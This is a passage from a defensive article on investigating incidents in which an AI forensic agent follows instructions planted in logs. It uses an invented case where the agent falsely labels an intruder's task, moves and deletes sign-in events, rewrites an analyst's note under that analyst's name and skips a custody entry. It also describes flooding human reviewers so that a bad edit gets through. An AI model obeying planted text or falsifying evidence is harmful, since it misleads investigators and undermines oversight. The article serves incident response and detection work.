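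The evidence server writes its entry before opening a file, so a crash would leave an entry without a read, whereas here there is a read without an entry. More likely, the agent's account opened the image directly in storage. If so, the account could bypass the separate write path, which is more serious than the missing entry. The team should close that route, check what the agent did around 14:26, and add a late custody entry that cites the storage log. The new entry should give both the time of the read and the time the entry was written, so that nobody mistakes it for one made at 14:26.

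Totals alone can mislead, because

storage reads − custody entries = reads without an entry − entries without a read

A difference of one between the totals could mean one missing entry, or three missing entries and two false entries for reads that never took place. Even if the totals are equal, missing and false entries could cancel out. Matching individual events avoids this problem.

The comparison also depends on the two counts being independent. If the evidence server produces both, a read that bypasses the server is missing from both. Many storage services record individual reads only if the customer enables it, so the team has to enable it before an incident.

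### Evidence the agent never collected

Suppose planted text persuades the agent that FS-2 is irrelevant, so the agent never opens that server's log. Storage shows no reads of that log and the custody log has no entries for it, so the counts agree. The numbering has no gaps and the heartbeats continue. The agent activity log is also complete, because it lists only the calls the agent made.

Measures of an agent's performance can hide the same problem. Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, gave every row of a phone's databases an identifier so that anyone could trace a model's findings to their source. The model reported 42 items, of which 40 were correct. The paper reports 100% recall, meaning that the model found every relevant item, but calculates this by assuming that the model missed nothing. The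 identifiers make it easy to check the items that the model reported, but they don't show whether it missed any.

The best remedy is to have something other than the agent list the evidence it must collect. A program could search the central logs for every machine that jlee's account signed in to, then require the agent to collect a standard set of evidence from each. FS-2 would be on the list because of the 11:15 sign-in, so its missing log would be noticeable. The list would still omit machines that never sent their logs to the central server and actions that no system recorded. It would also be too short if the intruder used a second account that nobody has noticed.

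### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

Many systems leave the final check to a person, but automation bias can weaken that check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

The most relevant experiment comes from Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 security analysts each sort 25 real emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group did not. Bono replaced some of the agent's correct verdicts with false ones that had plausible explanations.

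| Agent's false verdict | Analysts fooled, with agent | Same mistake, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email called malicious | 54% | 48% |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. When the agent had wrongly cleared an attack, the analysts were much more likely to miss it if they could see the agent's verdict, which resembles how the models in Liu and Gao's study responded to false assurances. The analysts had some reason to trust the agent, since Bono had told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct. But a planted instruction to call a task harmless produces the same kind of false verdict.

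Long sessions seem to make people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who reviewed a coding agent's commands. Only 13.6% rejected a clearly dangerous command that appeared partway through. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the study to support a change to its product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own systems. In a separate experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions one at a time had a higher rejection rate but still accepted 96 of 238 actions (40%) that went beyond the agent's task.

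Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, looks more encouraging. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in only 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others. The pathologists recorded their own estimates before seeing the advice, which may have made them harder to sway. A case system could do the same by showing the examiner WS-14's task first and the agent's label only after the examiner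 has chosen their own.

The content of the approval screen also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. An examiner should therefore see the old value, the new value and the relevant line of evidence together.

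### Approving 300 entries a day

Suppose a team's agents produce 300 draft entries a day and a person must approve each one. Bono's analysts took about two minutes per email. (The paper labels the times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.) At that speed, review would take ten hours a day, more than one person's full shift. At ten seconds per entry, it would take 50 minutes, but nobody can open the evidence and compare it with an entry in ten seconds.

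Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, offers a simple model of fatigue. A reviewer catches every problem up to a capacity of *C* items, after which reliability falls by two percentage points per item until it reaches 20%:

*r(n)* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *r(n)* is the chance of catching a problem in the *n*th item. With a capacity of 50, the team's 300 entries give these results, if false entries are equally likely anywhere in the queue:

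| Reviewers | Entries each | Time each, at two minutes | False entries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 10 hours | 39% |
| 3 | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 76% |
| 6 | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 100% |

The last figure is too optimistic because the formula assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. Bono's analysts missed 46% of wrongly cleared emails in a queue of only 25. At that rate, if three of the 300 entries falsely cleared something, a reviewer's chance of catching all three would be 0.54³, or about 16%.

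Turan also simulated a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who approved actions proposed by a coding agent. When the system sent the reviewer every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% did. These results come from an assumed formula, not measurements of real people, but they show how asking for more approvals could make a system less safe.

### Whether reviewers can check only some entries

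The team can reduce the load by checking a random sample, which works well for finding common mistakes and measuring how often an agent makes them. If 15 of the 300 entries are wrong, a sample of 30 has about an 80% chance of including at least one. Sampling gives little protection against an intruder who needs only one false entry, because the same sample has a 10% chance of including it. To raise that chance to 95%, the team would have to check 285 entries.

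Another proposal is to show reviewers only the entries that remove or downgrade something. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a similar argument from Microsoft, that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. If 45 of the 300 entries remove or downgrade something, one person can check them in an hour and a half. This proposal is better because it directs reviewers to the reassuring claims that both people and models tend to accept too easily.

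Bono draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. Because analysts usually agreed with the agent's "not malicious" verdicts, he recommends that they not review them. This may be sensible for ordinary phishing reports, where the agent is usually right and its mistakes are accidental. But in a break-in investigation, the intruder can choose which mistake the agent makes, so the team should review these verdicts more carefully.

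The rule also needs a wider definition than "remove or downgrade". The false "vendor update" label does neither, because the task had no earlier rating. Moving jlee's first sign-in to 5 March removes nothing either. The rule should cover every entry that marks something as harmless, changes a time, merges events or narrows the scope of the investigation. A program should identify these entries from the fields that changed, because a steered agent could describe a harmful edit as routine.

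An intruder could try to exhaust the reviewers by planting text that makes the agent produce many harmless-looking edits. In Turan's simulation, when the system sent most routine actions for approval, 50 extra actions were enough to get a malicious one past the reviewer 40% of the time. The attack didn't begin to work until there were about 100 extra actions when the system sent only about a quarter of routine actions for approval. A team can make the attack harder still by limiting how many entries an agent may submit in an hour, and by treating a sudden rise as a reason to check what the agent has been reading.

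## Rebuilding a case after the agent is suspected

On the afternoon of 7 March, an analyst working on the invented case opens the sign-in log and finds jlee's first sign-in at 09:02 on 3 March. The timeline gives 02:00 on 5 March, and the agent activity log shows that the agent changed it. The team can't yet tell whether the agent made a mistake or followed planted text, and it doesn't know what else the agent changed. It should prepare for planted text, because some of the evidence it would need may soon disappear. The work has six steps:

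1. Withdraw the agent's write access, but keep its session.
2. Preserve the agent's instructions and everything it read and did.
3. Find the earliest moment at which it read hostile text.
4. Treat everything it wrote after that as doubtful.
5. Rebuild the timeline from source logs, by a route the agent never touched.
6. Compare the two versions and record each difference as a correction.

### Stopping the agent without losing its session

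Closing the agent's program could destroy the best evidence, because some agents keep the conversation only in working memory or on a temporary machine that disappears when the session ends. An administrator should instead remove the agent's permissions in the case system, the custody log and the evidence store, which leaves the session intact. The team can then pause the program and, if it runs on a virtual machine, save a snapshot of that machine.

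The administrator has to close every route the agent could use, including command lines, saved logins and other MCP servers. If the agent works through an analyst's account, the team must suspend that login and give the analyst a new one. The team should also pause any other agent that has read the altered case, and extend the retention period of the source logs in case the agent shortened it.

Nobody should ask the agent to explain its actions yet. A question adds text to the session, and in some systems this can make the conversation long enough to trigger an automatic summary that replaces the older messages. The answer would be weak evidence anyway, since the model would produce it from a conversation that may still contain the planted text.

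### What to preserve

*When the AI lies to its own logs*, a 2026 blog post for incident responders, warns that the relevant data often expires within seven to thirty days. The agent worked on the invented case on 6 March, so under a seven-day limit its session data would expire by 13 March.

| What to save | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Prompts, including standing instructions and tool descriptions | The agent's task and the rules it had |
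| Retrieved text, exactly as the model received it | Whether planted text reached the model, and when |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | Which entries the agent changed, and sometimes their old values |
| Memory, meaning notes the agent carries between sessions | Whether planted text could affect later sessions |
| Model version and settings | Which system made the edits |
| The agent's account and permissions that day | What else it could have changed |
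| The case record in its altered state | What colleagues read before the correction |

Investigators need the retrieved text even if they have the original log, because the model may have received a shortened field or words that a person can't see. Someone other than the agent should hash the saved files, put them in locked storage and write their custody entries.

If the agent could write to its own activity log, the team also needs a second source for what the agent did. The blog post calls such a log an untrusted witness. The case system's login records, each MCP server's logs and the model provider's records may help.

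### A tool for collecting agent sessions

AgentDFIR is a small open-source project that collects the files coding agents leave on a computer. It supports Claude Code, which runs Protocol SIFT, along with Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and several others. It copies session transcripts and configuration files without altering them, hashes each file as it copies it, and keeps hash-chained logs of collection and custody. It records each failure, such as a file it had no permission to read. It never runs a suspect program, even to get its version number.

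Claude Code reads standing instructions from a memory file called CLAUDE.md. AgentDFIR can trace each line of that file to the session and agent that wrote it, and show whether a person's request or a tool's output prompted the change. A line that came from a tool's output could be planted text that the agent saved for later.

AgentDFIR grades each action by the evidence that it took place:

| Grade | Meaning | Example from the invented case |
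|---|---|---|
| Requested | A person asked for it | An analyst asked for a copy of WS-14's memory |
| Reported | The model stated that it happened | The agent wrote that it had made the copy |
| Observed | The transcript contains the tool call | The transcript shows the call at 10:05 |
| Corroborated | Independent evidence confirms it | WS-14's own log shows the copying program at 10:05 |
| Contradicted | Independent evidence shows it didn't happen | WS-14's complete log shows no such program |
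| Unknown | There is too little evidence | WS-14's log for that hour is missing |

These grades cover only the agent's actions, so the agent can still reach a false conclusion from a corroborated tool call and mislabel the evidence. The tool depends on files that the agent may have been able to edit, and it can't collect a transcript from a vendor's cloud unless the vendor exports one. This description of its features comes from the project itself, so a team should try the tool on a practice case first.

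### Finding the first hostile text

Suppose the saved session contains these events from 6 March:

| Time | What the agent did | What the team finds |
|---|---|---|
| 09:45 | Read the case record | No planted text |
| 09:52 | Read jlee's sign-in records | An instruction in the user agent field |
| 10:05 | Copied WS-14's memory | No custody entry |
| 10:31 | Read WS-14's scheduled tasks | A second instruction |
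| 10:34 | Labelled the task a vendor update | False label |
| 10:40 | Changed the time of the first sign-in | False time |
| 10:41 | Deleted the FS-2 sign-in | Missing event |
| 10:43 | Rewrote the analyst's note | False author |

The team would probably find the instruction in the scheduled task first, because the false label leads directly to it. If the team stopped there, it would trust everything the agent did before 10:31 and might attribute the missing custody entry to an ordinary fault. The team therefore has to search all the text the model received, including its memory and anything it took from another agent. An ordinary search program is the safest tool for this.

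A search can still miss hostile text that looks like normal evidence. If the team isn't confident that it has found all such text, it should use the time when the agent first read anything the intruder could have written. In this case that is also 09:52, when the agent read the user agent field.

Entries that don't carry the agent's name may also be unreliable. The agent rewrote one note under the analyst's name, so the team has to identify its edits from tool calls and login records. Colleagues may also have copied the agent's conclusions into their own entries. Anything the agent wrote before 09:52 may still be wrong, but not because of this planted text.

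Investigators need not suspect every session the agent has run. A model doesn't normally carry a conversation from one session into the next, so a separate session is unaffected if it started without the saved memory and never read the planted text or the altered case.

### Rebuilding from the source logs

To rebuild the timeline, someone who did not work with the agent should export the logs again from the central servers, using a different account and a different computer. The agent's own exports can't be relied on, because it could write to the folder that holds them. The same person should build the new timeline before looking at the old one, so that they don't start the search at 5 March just because the old timeline does.

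The team also shouldn't take the search period or the list of machines from the altered case. It could search from two weeks before the alert and include every machine that jlee's account reached. That would bring FS-2 back into the investigation even though its sign-in is missing from the timeline.

Comparing the two versions gives a different result for each of the five tamperings:

| Tampering | Can the source logs reverse it? | What the team can recover |
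|---|---|---|
| Moved first sign-in | Yes | The sign-in log gives 09:02 on 3 March |
| Deleted FS-2 sign-in | Yes | FS-2's log gives 11:15 on 3 March |
| False "vendor update" label | Yes, after a new examination | WS-14's logs show which account created the task and which program it runs |
| Rewritten note | Only in part | The events, but not the analyst's words |
| Missing custody entry | No | Some facts for a late entry |

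The agent read the case record at 09:45, before it changed anything, so the saved result of that tool call should contain the original wording of the analyst's note. Without that copy, the analyst would have to write a new note from memory and date it 7 March.

The custody entry is the hardest to repair because no source log recorded it. The activity log shows that the agent copied WS-14's memory at 10:05 on 6 March, but it can't show who else opened or replaced the file before the team noticed the gap. If the copying program sent a hash to another system at 10:05, the team can prove that the file hasn't changed since. A hash first made on 7 March can't rule out changes before then. The storage service's access log may narrow the gap if someone had enabled it.

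A fresh copy of WS-14's memory can't replace the old image, but the team can still use the old image to find leads. If the old image shows a connection to an outside address, the firewall's log may record the same connection, and the team can cite that log without relying on the image.

All of this works only if the source logs still exist and the intruder didn't alter them. If FS-2's log had expired, the deleted sign-in might survive only in the agent's saved tool output.

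### Recording the differences

The case system in this example overwrites old values, so the team saves the altered version before it corrects anything. It then enters each correction in a separate append-only log:

| Author and time | Correction |
|---|---|
| Analyst, 7 March, 17:10 | jlee's first sign-in was at 09:02 on 3 March, not 02:00 on 5 March. Source: central sign-in log. The agent changed the time at 10:40 on 6 March. |
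| Analyst, 7 March, 17:14 | Restores jlee's sign-in to FS-2 at 11:15 on 3 March. Source: FS-2's log. The agent deleted the entry at 10:41 on 6 March. |
| Analyst, 7 March, 17:30 | Late custody entry. The agent copied WS-14's memory at 10:05 on 6 March. Handling between then and 17:25 on 7 March is unknown. |

The corrections give the order of events but don't say that the planted text caused the edits. If the team concludes that it did, that belongs in a separate finding with its own evidence. If the team made checkpoints before 09:52, it can also use them to confirm that an older copy of the case is genuine.

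The corrected timeline then has to reach everyone who received the false one, starting with whoever chose the backup for WS-14, because the 4 March copy contains the intruder's task.

### Why a rerun cannot replace the saved session

Giving the agent the same request again may not reproduce its edits. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) describes agents as nondeterministic, meaning that the same starting conditions can lead to different actions. A model usually picks each word partly at random from several likely ones. One different word can lead to a different tool call, which returns different text and can change the agent's later actions.

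Turning off that randomness helps but may not be enough. Small differences in how a provider's computers carry out the arithmetic can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The provider may also have updated the model since 6 March, and the case and the logs have certainly changed.

A team might wrongly clear the agent because its reruns look normal. In Nakajima's results, planted text hid the evidence in 34% of trials for one combination of model and request. If the agent in the invented case were equally vulnerable, a single rerun would look normal about two times in three, and five independent reruns would all look normal about one time in eight.

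Reruns can still help establish the cause. Suppose the team runs the agent on a copy of the evidence, 50 times with the planted text and 50 times without it. If the agent moves the first sign-in in 17 of the runs with the text and in none of the runs without it, the text can clearly produce that edit. This makes it more likely that the text did so on 6 March, but only the saved session shows what the model received and requested that day. The test needs an isolated copy of the case system, or the planted text could cause damage again.

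Most forensic tools, unlike the model, give the same output every time they run on the same disk image. The team can rerun the tool that listed WS-14's scheduled tasks and compare the new list with the saved one. If the lists differ and the tool's version and settings haven't changed, someone or something may have altered the saved output or the image.

### Whether this discards too much of the case

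The agent read hostile text seven minutes after it started, so the procedure puts nearly all its work in doubt. The same thing will happen in most break-in investigations, because the agent's job is to read the intruder's traces. A manager could reasonably object that a rule that discards almost all of the agent's work makes the agent pointless, and that the team is losing hours while an intruder may still be in the network.

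A doubtful entry stays in the case until someone checks it. Suppose the agent made 112 entries after 09:52 on 6 March. If 80 of them state a simple fact and cite a log record, a program can compare them with the new log exports in minutes. A person must check the other 32. At ten minutes each, that takes five hours and 20 minutes, so two analysts could finish in an afternoon. They should begin with the entries that affect which backup to restore and whom to notify. Each confirmed entry should name the person or program that checked it and the evidence used.

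This answers most of the objection, but checking entries one by one won't reveal that the FS-2 sign-in is missing, so the team also has to rebuild the timeline, even if every surviving entry is true. The manager's point about time is fair for a minor incident. If the agent only sorted spam reports, for example, the team might reasonably delete its labels and start again.

### What official guidance covers

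NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published their guidance on 16 October 2026. It uses "super intelligence" (SI) where most earlier documents use "AI", and sets out ten voluntary practices. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments where developers test models.

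The practices most relevant to a doubtful case are practice 4, validating and securing an organisation's monitors, and practice 5, collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. For an investigation agent, the activity log is one such monitor, so the agent should have no way to edit it. Before an incident, the team should also test that the log records every tool call. Retaining evidence would mean keeping the session as well as the final report.

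NIST, NSA and CISA advise running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible. This limits what an agent can carry from one job to the next, but the session is lost when the machine is deleted unless the team exports it first.

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of an "SI control incident" excludes the invented case more directly, because it requires significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. A footnote gives prompt injection as an example of direction by an adversary, so edits resulting from planted text don't count as the primary cause of a control incident.

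In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as actions outside the user's intent. That wording would include a manipulated agent, but the definition in the guidance is the one to follow.

The altered case still meets the existing US definition of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which the guidance quotes in another footnote. But on 7 March the team doesn't know which kind of incident it has. If the team finds no planted text, the agent's edits may be a control incident after all. The team needs the same saved session to decide, so it should preserve the evidence before classifying the incident.

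NIST's general guide to incident response leaves a similar gap. Nelson (2026) says in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that the current version doesn't assume defenders use AI. Nelson's slides consider AI as a victim, as a deceiver and as something that multiplies the work of either side. An investigation agent that follows planted text fits two of these roles, since it multiplies the defender's work and is also the intruder's victim.

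### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open industry project, wrote its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) for defenders in general. The framework lists indirect prompt injection as a type of incident, so it fits the invented case better than the US guidance does. However, its example is an assistant that reveals restricted information, not one that falsifies a record.

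CoSAI recommends containing an incident by disabling the agent's tools or returning to an earlier model, and by isolating affected systems. In its sample division of duties, an engineer takes the model offline and an incident commander is accountable for the decision. Its sample playbooks include one for prompt injection and others for text planted in an agent's memory.

Disabling the agent's tools is the better first step because it stops further edits without changing the session. The team could wait to return to an earlier model until it has recorded the version in use. The framework also recommends cleansing data during recovery. This makes sense for a poisoned training set, but in a break-in investigation the poisoned data is evidence, so the team should copy the agent's memory before cleaning it and leave the source logs unchanged.

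Practice 7 of the US guidance is also useful here. It asks organisations to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. The agent should return with a new session, a clean memory and no permission to change existing entries. The team can then give it the preserved evidence in a practice case and check whether it still makes the five edits.

Few teams will have rehearsed this. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organisations surveyed by ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors and security staff, had not run an exercise for an AI incident. In a basic exercise, one colleague uses the agent's account to change five entries in a practice case, and the others have an afternoon to find and correct them. This requires no planted text. The team also learns whether it keeps its logs long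 enough and whether anyone on the late shift can withdraw the agent's access.
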